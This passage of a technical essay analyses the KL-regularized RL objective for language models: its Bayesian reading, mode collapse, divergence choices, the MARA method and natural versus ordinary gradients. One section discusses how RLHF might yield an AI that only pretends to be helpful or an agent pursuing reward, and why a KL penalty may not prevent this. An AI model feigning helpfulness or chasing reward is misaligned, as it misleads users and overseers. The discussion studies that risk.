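β sets that strength. Halving β squares every likelihood, which has the same effect as receiving the same verdict twice. Tilting the example at β = 1 gives (0.74, 0.20, 0.06), and tilting the result again at β = 1 gives (0.43, 0.32, 0.26), the target for β = 0.5. (The factors multiply, so the order of such updates makes no difference to the target, though it may to a trained network.) A statistician may count a test result twice only if there were two tests. A developer may count it as often as seems useful. Korbak and colleagues admit that the Bayesian perspective offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters, and β is one of them.

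If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the odds of a correct answer under π\* are exp(1/β) times the odds under π₀. Wrong answers keep some probability at any positive β, so π\* is only approximately π₀ conditioned on being correct.

| Correct under π₀ | Correct under π\*, β = 1 | Correct under π\*, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 19% | 99.95% |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 2% |

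The optimum approaches true conditioning as β approaches zero. At β = 0.1, the approximation is excellent for the easier problem but useless for the harder one.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest making the evidence less arbitrary by asking people for the probability that an output has some yes/no property and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward. At β = 1, this gives the distribution of outputs conditioned on that property, if people's probabilities are right. At β = 0.5, it would give the distribution of outputs that two independent judges with those probabilities both accept. Where such estimates aren't available, they recommend a bounded reward, which at least limits the size of the update.

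A posterior normally describes uncertainty about the world or, in Bayesian treatments of neural networks, about the right weights. π\* is instead a distribution over responses that specifies how often to give each one, and the network that approximates it has a single set of weights. The formula also doesn't account for uncertainty about the reward. A score of 1 from a reward model trained on ten comparisons changes π\* exactly as much as a score of 1 from a model trained on ten thousand.

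The formula applies to each prompt separately, so π\* also carries nothing over from one prompt to the next. By contrast, someone who infers from one conversation that an author is a careful chemist will expect careful chemistry from that author in the next.

### In-context learning, fine-tuning and RL in one frame

In-context learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, is closer to Bayesian updating in the usual sense. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) describes in-context learning, supervised fine-tuning and KL-penalized reinforcement learning in the same two steps, constructing a target distribution and then fitting a model to it.

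For in-context learning, Fan assumes that a task is drawn at random and that examples are then drawn from that task. The best prediction for a new question averages the predictions of all possible tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities given the examples. These probabilities form a posterior over hypotheses, conditioned on real data. A network trained on enough tasks can approximate the average directly, without changing its weights. Supervised fine-tuning does change the weights, to fit a target supplied by the training data, while KL-penalized reinforcement learning uses π\* as the target.

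Fan calls π\* a *generalized* Bayes posterior and exp(r/β) a *pseudo*-likelihood. Both terms are accurate, because the update follows Bayes' rule but exp(r/β), the factor that multiplies the prior, need not be the probability of anything.

The methods differ more in the second step than in the first. Fan fits the model by minimizing KL(π\*‖π_θ), which amounts to supervised training on samples from π₀, each weighted by exp(r/β). Maximizing J instead minimizes KL(π_θ‖π\*). Both divergences are zero at π\*, so the difference vanishes if the network can represent π\* and training finds it. Otherwise the two methods make different compromises, because Fan's objective heavily penalizes giving too little probability to responses that are likely under π\*, while J heavily penalizes producing responses that are very unlikely under π\*.

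Fan's tests on Qwen3 models illustrate that methods with the same target can update a network in different directions. With samples anchored to the reference model, PPO and GRPO changed the last two layers in practically identical directions (a cosine similarity of 1.000 for all three random seeds). GRPO and the weighted supervised method had cosine similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, close to perpendicular. In a separate comparison on 256 mathematics problems, the model trained with a reward-weighted method solved 106, the supervised fine-tuned model 100, the GRPO model 97 and the untrained model 83. The differences between the three trained models are within statistical error. Fan claims equivalence only for the targets and the general form of the updates, and the cosine measurements support that caution.

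### Conditioning on luck

So far, the response has fully determined the reward. When an agent searches the web, runs experiments or negotiates with a person, its reward also depends on events it does not choose, and the Bayesian interpretation can be badly wrong.

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.1 on average. Let π₀ choose each option half the time, and let β = 0.1. If we condition whole histories on optimality, chance events included, the value of an option is its soft value, β·log E[exp(r/β)]. For the gamble this is

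$$0.1\times\log\left(0.9+0.1\,e^{10}\right)\approx 0.77,$$

which beats 0.5. The posterior odds favour the gamble by about 15 to 1. In fact, with these numbers any gamble with more than a 0.7% chance of winning 1 would beat the sure 0.5.

The calculation correctly infers what the agent probably did, given that things went very well. In most high-reward histories, the agent gambled and won, so the gamble succeeds 99.96% of the time under the posterior. But the agent can adopt only the posterior's choices, so the real gamble still succeeds 10% of the time.

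| How the agent chooses | Probability of gambling | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|
| As under π₀ | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Conditioning on success, luck included | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| With the odds held fixed | 0.02 | 0.49 |

An agent that acts on the naive posterior does worse than one that never updated at all.

Levine traces this risk-seeking to a hidden assumption. Conditioning on optimality changes the probabilities of both the agent's actions and the environment's responses, as if the agent could influence both and were penalized for departing from the true odds. The value of 0.77 is the prize of 1 minus a penalty of 0.1 × log(1/0.1) ≈ 0.23 for turning a 10% chance into a certainty.

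Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed. He again looks for the distribution over histories closest to the posterior, but considers only distributions in which the environment behaves as it really does. The terms for the environment then cancel, leaving the average reward minus a penalty on the agent's choices. Values now average over chance events in the ordinary way, and the exponential applies only to the agent's choices. The gamble is worth 0.1 and the sure option 0.5, so the odds favour the sure option by exp(4), or about 55 to 1. Levine calls this a form of structured variational inference, and concedes that it is a bit unsatisfying to depart from the plain probabilistic model.

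The repaired objective is J, as long as the penalty covers only the agent's own choices. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty therefore does not have the bias toward gambles. The closed form π₀·exp(r/β), however, fails when applied to entire transcripts that include the environment's replies. Similarly, when the reward is noisy, for instance because a judge's scores vary from one reading to the next, the reward in the formula should be the average score.

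The posterior that *Agentic Monte Carlo* aims to sample does include luck in the environment's transitions, because the paper defines the policy to include those transitions. This is harmless in a simulator, where one can run the task 15 times and keep the run that went well. When the task involves real purchases or real patients, the other 14 runs also have consequences.

### Uncertainty that a trial would resolve

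An agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know the rewards, so it has to decide whether to use the best option it knows or try one it knows little about. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) objects that the "posterior" of control as inference bears no general relation to the probability that an option is best given what the agent has seen, because it uses the expected reward and ignores how uncertain that expectation is.

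Their simplest example has many actions. One is known to give a reward of 1, a second gives either always +2 or always −2, with equal probability, and the rest give slightly less than 1. An agent with many rounds ahead should try the second action once. If the reward is +2, the agent can keep using that action. If it is −2, the agent has lost 3 relative to the safe action and can switch. But the second action's expected reward is 0, so with 100 actions, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the exponential rule tries it about once in two million rounds.

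Their alternative, K-learning, exponentiates before averaging over the agent's uncertainty about each action's value, which is the same operation that overvalued the gamble. Optimism helps here because one trial is enough to learn the unknown action's value, and that knowledge makes up for the reward risked. The gamble's odds stay at 10% however often one plays, so optimism about it lowers the expected reward every time. In their example, the expected loss relative to always choosing the best action is 1.5 for the optimal learner and at most 2.2 for K-learning. For the exponential rule, it grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that the standard methods perform very well where exploration isn't the main difficulty.

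Despite this objection, π\* is still the optimum of J, because its definition assumes that the reward of every response is known. The objection does count against treating the Bayesian reading as an account of how a learner should search. If a model writes C once in a hundred tries, π\* provides no basis for trying C more often before the first C has appeared.

### Does one want a distribution at all?

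Korbak and colleagues assume that collapse onto the best response would be bad even if that response really were the best. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2019 work by Ziegler and colleagues, disagreed in a public discussion of the argument. He thought separating modelling from inference was valuable, but argued that in practice one should often aim for a policy with no randomness, because the best action isn't random and one wants the output that looks best. If a user needs ten different samples, the reward should be designed to favour them, for example by scoring each attempt on whether it succeeds given that the earlier ones failed. Staying close to a distribution of web text seemed like a hack to him. He valued the penalty mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

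Korbak and colleagues anticipate part of this in a footnote on tasks such as translation. They argue that a full distribution lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. Methods that draw many samples and combine them, for example by taking the most common final answer, can do much better. Both points are sound, but neither fully answers Christiano's. Someone who takes the most common of forty answers still wants one answer. And even if the probabilities in π₀ are accurate, those in π\* will be accurate only if exp(r/β) is a real likelihood, which it usually isn't.

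Evan Hubinger defended the Bayesian reading on other grounds. He wanted RLHF to produce an actual conditional of the original model, meaning the distribution π₀ would have given some further fact. If people never manage to give good feedback on goals like telling the truth, staying close to existing data protects against optimizing bad feedback. If the goal is a model that predicts the world well, staying close to the data also serves that goal, and the KL penalty lets one interpret feedback as selecting which prediction to ask for.

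Jacob Hilton, another alignment researcher, doubted that the theory mattered much at the time. He expected that when training changes the policy only a little, any method that raises reward and limits the change would work. With a well-tuned PPO, the KL penalty could even be removed, since PPO already limits each step. With much heavier optimization, he expected a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, where the reinforcement learning view might be useful again.

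Korbak replied to other participants who had raised points like Christiano's. He granted that for an agent acting in an environment, a single best action in each situation is arguably what one wants. He suggested that the disagreement is mostly philosophical. Staying close to the original distribution may have only instrumental value if one wants a decision-maker and text is just a means to that end. But if one wants a knowledgeable system to consult, closeness to the knowledge and habits of inference in human text might be valuable in itself.

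I find this a fair statement of the disagreement, and the mathematics can't decide it.

 The choice between these goals comes before any choice of β or algorithm.

### Which conditional does the reward select?

Hubinger's defence assumes that the feedback picks out the intended conditional. Hubinger and colleagues examine that assumption as the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that RLHF turns a predictive model into one that predicts under some particular condition, rather than into, say, an agent that pursues reward. They consider it plausible but uncertain.

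Even if training does amount to conditioning the original model on something, many conditions fit the same reward. If developers reward helpfulness, the trained model might behave as if its text came from a very helpful AI. It might equally behave as if the text came from an AI pretending to be helpful, or as if the text were helpful, whoever wrote it. Similarly, a model rewarded for beautiful images might behave as if the world were more beautiful, as if the images suited one rater's taste, or as if they were made by someone trying to flatter that rater.

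This is consistent with the uniqueness of π\*, because the distribution over responses to the training prompts can be unique even when more than one explanation fits it. If we treat π₀ as a mixture of possible authors, it might give a helpful author a probability of 2% and a pretender 1%. Tilting multiplies each author's probability by that author's average of exp(r/β). If the two write the same responses to the training prompts, they get the same factor, so the odds between them stay at the 2 to 1 set by the prior, however small β is.

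The ambiguity matters on prompts that training didn't cover, where the pretender may act differently. If the reward is defined on those prompts, the formula still defines a target, but no training signal moves the network towards it. The network's behavior there depends on how it generalizes. Adding prompts on which the candidates behave differently and receive different rewards would help, but using a better optimizer on the same prompts would not.

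Even a network that matches π\* may not be a conditioned predictor, because π\* constrains the network's outputs but not how it computes them. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which a predictor could become an agent. Training might keep only the part of the network that models a helpful agent's planning and use that planning directly. Or the right condition might be so complicated to encode that the simpler solution is an agent that has a simple goal and works out for itself how to earn reward.

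They think a KL penalty would be an effective safeguard if the result of Korbak and colleagues held in practice, because the model would have to stay close to a predictor's distribution. But they note that models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning often settle on a narrow set of outputs in a way the theoretical limit doesn't predict. This suggests that the models may also depart from that limit in less visible ways.

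## Does the target itself reduce diversity?

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving diversity, because π\* is a reweighted version of π₀ rather than a single best response. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that with common settings π\* is itself concentrated on a few responses, so even a perfect optimizer would lose diversity. Both groups use the same formula but disagree about what it implies for the rewards, reference models and penalty weights that developers choose in practice.

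The regularized optimum gives positive probability to every response that π₀ can produce, but it can still produce one of them almost every time. At β = 0.1 in the A, B, C example, π\* gives C a probability of 0.9996, so a hundred samples would probably all be C. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the positive probabilities that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model's output concentrates on one kind of response, but positive probability alone does not rule that out.

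*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows that π\* has the smallest KL divergence from π₀ of any policy whose average reward is at least as high. The paper also notes that a policy can meet this standard and still concentrate on a narrow set of high-reward responses, because it can be close to π₀ without covering all the acceptable answers.

The target can also be more diverse than π₀. At β = 0.44, the example's target is (0.33, 0.32, 0.35), which is almost uniform, whereas π₀ assigns A a probability of 0.9.

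### The ratio between two responses

Dividing π\*(a) by π\*(b) cancels Z, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

So one can compute how much more often the target produces one response than another from the two responses' rewards and their probabilities under π₀, without considering any other responses.

Suppose π₀ gives a and b the same probability, and a's reward is higher by 0.1. At β = 0.1, the target favours a by a factor of e, about 2.7. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. The probabilities of two long texts under π₀ can also differ by this much, since an average difference of 0.2 in log-probability per token adds up to 100 over 500 tokens. Broad categories of response usually differ far less, so a small, consistent reward gap between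 them is enough to put nearly all of the target's probability on the category with the higher reward.

Such a gap may reflect a mild disagreement among people. If 60% of labelers prefer *a* to *b*, an InstructGPT-style reward model scores *a* higher than *b* by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If the two are equally likely under π₀, the target favors *a* by 1.5 to 1 at β = 1, which matches the labelers, but by about 58 to 1 at β = 0.1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude in this way. They propose separate weights for the two parts of the penalty, one that rewards varied output and one that rewards text that is likely under π₀.

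When the better response is also the rarer one, the target gives both the same probability at exactly one value of β. For B and C that value is 1/log 9 ≈ 0.46, which is why B is more likely at β = 0.5 and C at β = 0.25. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this prediction on a distribution over 100 tokens with two groups of good answers. The rewards were 0.75 and 1.0, and the log-probabilities under the reference were about −4.05 and −5.95, so the preference should switch at β ≈ 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13. The trained policy did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, so the target accounts for the concentration in this small system.

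### Equally rewarded answers as a diagnostic

If a and b have the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same under π\* as under π₀ for any β. If one correct answer is 100 times as likely as another under π₀, it is still 100 times as likely under π\*. The rare answer can become more likely, but only by the same factor as the common one.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of the target because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability. That property is reasonable to want, but calling its absence "collapse" is misleading here, because the imbalance was already in π₀ and the target neither creates nor worsens it.

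If training changes the proportions among equally rewarded answers, the target can't be the cause, so the change must come from the optimizer, the samples or the network. This test requires the rewards to be exactly equal, including any length penalty or formatting bonus. An entropy bonus in the objective also changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues derive a formula under which a bonus with the same weight as the KL penalty would reduce a 100 to 1 ratio between two equally rewarded answers to 10 to 1.

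The test applies to a common complaint about training on checkable problems, that it raises pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, but lowers pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several studies that found this pattern. With rewards of 1 and 0, π\* multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), so both measures rise on every problem that π₀ gets right only some of the time. If the measure of correctness matches the reward, a policy whose pass@k falls has therefore moved away from the target. The same holds without the KL penalty, because a policy that maximizes reward alone would always be correct on these problems.

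GX-Chen and colleagues' own main experiment on equal rewards also suggests that the target isn't what reduces diversity. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 otherwise. Across several penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most of these settled on 1, which the base model favours, and the rest settled on 2. The target has the same ratio of 1s to 2s in every run, so runs that settle on opposite numbers can't all have reached it.

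In the 100-token system, by contrast, an answer that was 15 times as likely as another under the reference was also 15 times as likely after training. The policy started from a uniform distribution, so training created this imbalance, as the formula predicts. The language model had the same kind of target but mostly did not reach it.

### Would a different divergence help?

The penalty in J is KL(π‖π₀), often called the reverse KL. A popular remedy for lost diversity is to penalize the forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), which grows quickly when the policy stops producing outputs that π₀ produces. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) argues that the reverse KL speeds up the loss of diversity, while a forward-KL penalty makes the model keep rehearsing what it could already do. Li et al. report better pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries.

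To find the new target, drop the terms that don't depend on π and maximize

$$\sum_y\left[\pi(y)\,r(y)+\beta\,\pi_0(y)\log\pi(y)\right]$$

over distributions. By the same balancing argument as for J, r(y) + β·π₀(y)/π(y) must equal the same constant Λ for every response. Solving for π gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. (This assumes that π₀ can produce a response with the highest reward.)

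Two responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, so their ratio is again the ratio under π₀. Forward KL leaves the 100 to 1 imbalance exactly where it was. For unequal rewards, it isn't uniformly gentler either:

| β | Target with reverse KL (A, B, C) | Target with forward KL (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43, 0.32, 0.26 | 0.22, 0.04, 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.04, 0.01, 0.95 |

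At β = 0.5, switching to forward KL makes the target much more concentrated on C. At β = 0.1, the switch leaves more probability on A, the worst response.

Unlike reverse KL, forward KL guarantees that every response keeps at least a fraction β/(β + R) of its original probability, where R is the range of rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that fraction is 9%, whereas the reverse-KL target can cut a wrong answer's probability by a factor of up to 22,000. This floor could help a model retain old skills, as Li et al. intend, but it also protects bad responses.

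Much of the appeal of forward KL comes from a different setting, where a simple model has to approximate a complicated distribution. If a single bell curve has to fit two peaks, minimizing the reverse KL usually places the curve on one peak, while minimizing the forward KL spreads it over both. As with Fan's weighted training, this difference vanishes when the model is flexible enough to match the target. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that maximizing reward with a forward-KL penalty is not, in general, equivalent to minimizing a forward KL to any fixed target, so the bell-curve intuition doesn't carry over to reward maximization.

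Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that reinforcement learning reduces diversity because it approaches its target by minimizing the reverse KL, which makes the model concentrate on some of the target's high-probability regions and neglect others. If they are right, the loss of diversity comes from the optimizer or the limits of the network, and one can try a different method of approaching the same target.

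### Changing the reward to flatten the target

The ratio formula suggests two ways to change the target deliberately. *SAGE* (2026) changes the first factor, by reshaping the reference distribution in the penalty with a guide function. GX-Chen and colleagues change the second, by adding just enough reward to make up for a good response's low probability under π₀. They call the method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). For each batch of sampled responses, it works as follows:

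1. Choose a threshold τ above which a response counts as good.
2. Among the good responses, take the one with the highest probability under π₀ as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of each good response y with r(z) + β·log(π₀(z)/π₀(y)).
4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

Substituting the new reward into π₀(y)·exp(r/β) cancels π₀(y), so every good response has the same weight, π₀(z)·exp(r(z)/β). The relative weights of responses below the threshold don't change. If one correct answer is 100 times as likely as another under π₀ and β = 0.01, a bonus of only 0.01 × log 100 ≈ 0.046 gives the rarer answer equal weight.

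MARA also discards differences in reward above the threshold. With τ = 1 in the running example, B and C both count as good, and B is the anchor. At β = 0.1, C's reward drops from 2 to 1.22, and the target divides almost all its probability equally between B and C. This is an improvement only if the original difference in reward doesn't reflect a meaningful difference in quality.

The new target has a more awkward problem with long responses because it gives every good string the same probability. If a checker reads only the final answer, most of the strings that pass are long stretches of nonsense followed by the right number, and an exact optimizer would produce those. In practice, the policy starts near π₀ and rarely samples them, so MARA's usefulness depends partly on training not reaching its stated target.

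On the task with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs learned to give the two numbers about equally often without becoming less correct. The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user conversations and sampled ten responses to each open-ended test prompt. They compared MARA with two policy-gradient methods, GRPO and RLOO, the second of which they had modified.

| Model | Training reward | Reward from a second model on test prompts | Distinct responses out of 10 | Semantic diversity |
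|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for distinct responses are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version clearly differs from the others. None of the trained models recovered the untrained model's semantic diversity. The higher test rewards are more encouraging.

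The chemistry experiments used a language model that writes molecules as strings of symbols. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, resemblance to known drugs, and whether software could find a way to synthesize the molecule. With a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, the standard method, REINVENT, found 6,569 unique molecules scoring above 0.80, and MARA found 6,834. Above 0.85, REINVENT found 1,614 and MARA found 1,796, with standard deviations of 407 and 210. Gains were similar in a second task that allowed only one family of chemical reactions, where the count rose from 5,433 with REINVENT to 5,635 with MARA above 0.80, and from 1,098 to 1,235 above 0.85. At other settings of REINVENT's main parameter, MARA sometimes found fewer molecules. Structural diversity hardly changed, though by one measure it fell from 67 distinct clusters to 59. These results suggest a modest gain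 in efficiency, but they don't test whether the policy reached either target.

### Collapse that happens along the way

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute collapse to the practice of maximizing average reward. An outcome here is the end result of a response, such as its final answer, which many different texts may share. They analyze a policy that chooses directly among outcomes by applying a softmax to one adjustable score per outcome. When training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, with no KL penalty, the probabilities obey

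$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j,$$

where a_i is the reward of outcome i minus the current average. The advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability because the policy samples common outcomes more often. Two equally good outcomes have equal advantages, so the more common one pulls ahead.

Suppose a policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 1/3 and 1/6 and is wrong half the time. Integrating the equation, which includes no sampling noise, shows that the ratio of the first probability to the second rises from 2 to about 10 by the time 99% of answers are correct, and to about 28 at 99.9%.

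The drift comes from following the gradient in the softmax scores. When only reward counts, every division of probability between the two correct answers has the same value, so 28 to 1 scores no higher than 2 to 1. A natural policy gradient, which measures step size by change in the distribution, would remove the factor p_i and leave the ratio at 2 to 1. The theorem is therefore about the optimizer, and the equation doesn't support Sinha and colleagues' claim that the drift is a property of the objective that holds for any optimization algorithm. The theorem also doesn't apply unchanged to J, because the penalty adds a term that pulls the ratio back towards its value under π₀.

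Two other results fit this reading. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove that without a KL penalty, policy-gradient training from samples eventually settles on one of several equally good options. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes how diversity keeps falling without the penalty, while adding it preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. So Korbak and colleagues are right that the penalty helps compared with having none, though it doesn't guarantee a diverse target.

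As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the outcome's probability, estimated from its frequency in the sampled group. In the simple model, the policy then converges to probabilities proportional to reward, so equally good outcomes end up equally likely. The scaled objective is constant, because the average of r/p under p is the sum of all the rewards, whatever p is. The method still works because the update treats the dividing probability as a fixed number, so it is better described as a new training rule than as a new objective.

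Their clearest demonstration is a grid on which 35 paths lead to outcome A and 7 lead to outcome B, with equal rewards. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both outcomes early but eventually reached A nearly 100% of the time. If the entropy bonus applies to complete paths, the optimum makes all 42 paths equally likely, so it reaches A 83% of the time. The target therefore explains a preference for A but not the disappearance of B. With the scaling, the policy kept reaching both outcomes at similar rates.

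They also trained Gemma-3 4B to propose hypotheses consistent with limited evidence, a task for which researchers can list every valid answer. Each valid answer received a reward of 1. The scores are the share of valid answers that each trained model produced.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
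| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large improvements in coverage. But the comparison has no figures for the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether GRPO created the imbalance or that model already had it.

### Losing the ability to take another view

A model may give one answer by default and still give others on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measure these two behaviours separately. They trained models to favour one side in questions about everyday decisions, where the two options express opposing values such as individualism and collectivism. They then asked the models new questions, both neutrally and with an instruction to answer from a stated point of view.

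All three training methods tested (supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF) made the trained side dominant on neutral questions. The target predicts this for the RLHF runs, because the favoured option earns more reward. Those runs computed the average reward and the penalty exactly, by summing over the answer options, so sampling noise can't have caused the shift.

The models also became worse at following instructions to take the other side, and the decline was larger when the KL penalty was weaker. The target does not explain this decline, because the training prompts contained no such instructions. The decline came from how the network generalized.

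In most cases where a model couldn't be steered to a requested view, it also failed to recognize which option matched that view. Dierking and colleagues took Llama-3.1 models that had almost entirely lost both abilities and briefly trained them to identify the matching option. Both abilities rose above 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their trained default. Some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks, since the recognition prompts resemble the steering prompts. Still, the result shows that a model can have a narrow default and remain steerable.

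For the default itself, they propose changing the target. A developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and a second penalty in the objective discourages departures from that mix. The new optimum changes the total probability of each perspective but keeps the proportions of π\* among responses that share one. If π\* divides two perspectives 99 to 1, the developer asks for an even split, and the two penalties have equal weight, the result is about 10 to 1. This method avoids MARA's difficulty with long nonsense because it counts perspectives rather than strings. However, someone has to decide which perspectives to count, and a second model has to recognize them. In a preliminary test with two settings, training moved the mix closer to the requested one while raising the reward on a different value.

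## Does the route to the target matter, and what if training stops early?

Suppose the policy is a table with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response, and every update uses the exact gradient instead of an estimate from samples. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling gives the probabilities, so the table can represent π\* exactly. Even then, two training rules that start from the same π₀ and maximize the same reward can pass through very different policies. With a natural policy gradient, the policy is a tilted version of π₀ throughout training, so stopping early has the same effect as a KL penalty. Stopping early usually doesn't have this effect with the ordinary policy gradient.

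### Stopping early as a penalty

Write θ(y) for the logit of response y and r̄ for the average reward under the current policy. The gradient of the average reward is

$$\frac{\partial\,\bar r}{\partial\theta(y)}=\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr).$$

The factor π(y) appears because changing the logit of a rare response hardly changes the distribution. The natural gradient compensates by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much changes in the logits change the distribution. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that the ordinary gradient equals the Fisher matrix times the list of rewards. The natural gradient is therefore the list of rewards, apart from a constant added to every logit, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

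If training takes very small steps, each logit grows at the constant rate r(y). Starting from log π₀(y), it has reached log π₀(y) + t·r(y) after a total step size of t, so

$$\pi_t(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,\exp(t\,r(y))}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,\exp(t\,r(y'))}.$$

This is π\* with β = 1/t, so training for longer has the same effect as lowering β. Stopping at t = 2 gives exactly the optimum for β = 0.5, even though training used no KL penalty. In the A, B, C example, that optimum is (0.43, 0.32, 0.26).

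The steps don't have to be small. In the standard discrete version, described in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), each update multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of that action's value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With fixed rewards, ten updates of size 0.2 give the same policy as one update of size 2.

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, extend the result to problems in which an agent makes a sequence of choices. They prove that the policy at time t is

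$$\pi_t=\arg\max_{\pi}\left\{R(\pi)-\frac{1}{t}\,D(\pi,\pi_0)\right\},$$

where R(π) is the expected discounted reward and D(π, π₀) adds up the KL divergences in the different states, weighted by how often π visits each state. They call this the central path property, after a term from optimization.

The proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies with fixed weights, so its gradient is the same everywhere. As the policy follows the natural gradient, the derivative of the penalty function changes at a constant rate, and after time t it has changed by t times the reward. This is the condition for the penalized optimum with weight 1/t. When there is only one choice to make, this condition becomes log π_t − log π₀ = t·r, up to a constant.

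The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, and later rewards must be discounted. The starting policy must give every action a positive probability, and every policy that does so must visit every state. The natural gradient must weight states by how often the current policy visits them. Because the penalty covers only the agent's choices, the result avoids the bias toward gambles that comes from conditioning on luck.

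For text of limited length, the single-choice argument works without discounting. A table of next-token probabilities for every prefix can represent any distribution over complete responses, and the natural gradient changes that distribution in the same way whether one adjusts this table or a table of complete-response probabilities. Each token's log-probability then changes at a rate equal to its current advantage. Step size does matter at the token level, because the advantages change as the policy improves. One large step using the initial advantages repeats the error that Zhang found, while many small steps with updated advantages reach the correct optimum.

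Müller and Cayci show that if training continues indefinitely, the policy approaches the reward-maximizing policy closest to π₀, so equally good responses keep their original proportions. They also show that the shortfall in reward eventually shrinks exponentially. At t = 4.5 in the example, the policy is (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) and its average reward is 1.89 out of a possible 2.

### The ordinary gradient takes another route

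The ordinary gradient keeps the factor π(y). At the start of the example, r̄ = 0.11, and the two rules change the logits of A, B and C at these rates:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | −0.11 | 0.89 | 1.89 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.099 | 0.080 | 0.019 |

C has the highest reward, and the natural gradient raises its logit fastest. The ordinary gradient raises B's logit about four times as fast as C's because B starts out nine times as likely, so B grows first.

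For this small problem, we can calculate the whole route. The ordinary gradient never changes the sum of the logits, θ_A + θ_B + θ_C, or the quantity e^(−θ_A) + e^(−θ_C) − 2e^(−θ_B). Together, these two constants determine every policy on the path. The table compares some of these policies with the tilted policies that have the same average reward.

| Average reward | Ordinary gradient (A, B, C) | Tilted policy (A, B, C) | β of the tilted policy |
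|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.27, 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 1.00 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.34, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 1.47 | 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.13, 0.27, 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 1.89 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 | 0.22 |

Halfway through, the ordinary gradient has produced a policy that answers B 96% of the time. No value of β gives B more than 32%, so stopping here doesn't correspond to any penalty weight. (The values in the last row agree because the rewards are evenly spaced.) At the same average reward of 1.00, the ordinary gradient's policy is also further from π₀, with a KL divergence of 2.22 compared with 1.27 for the tilted policy.

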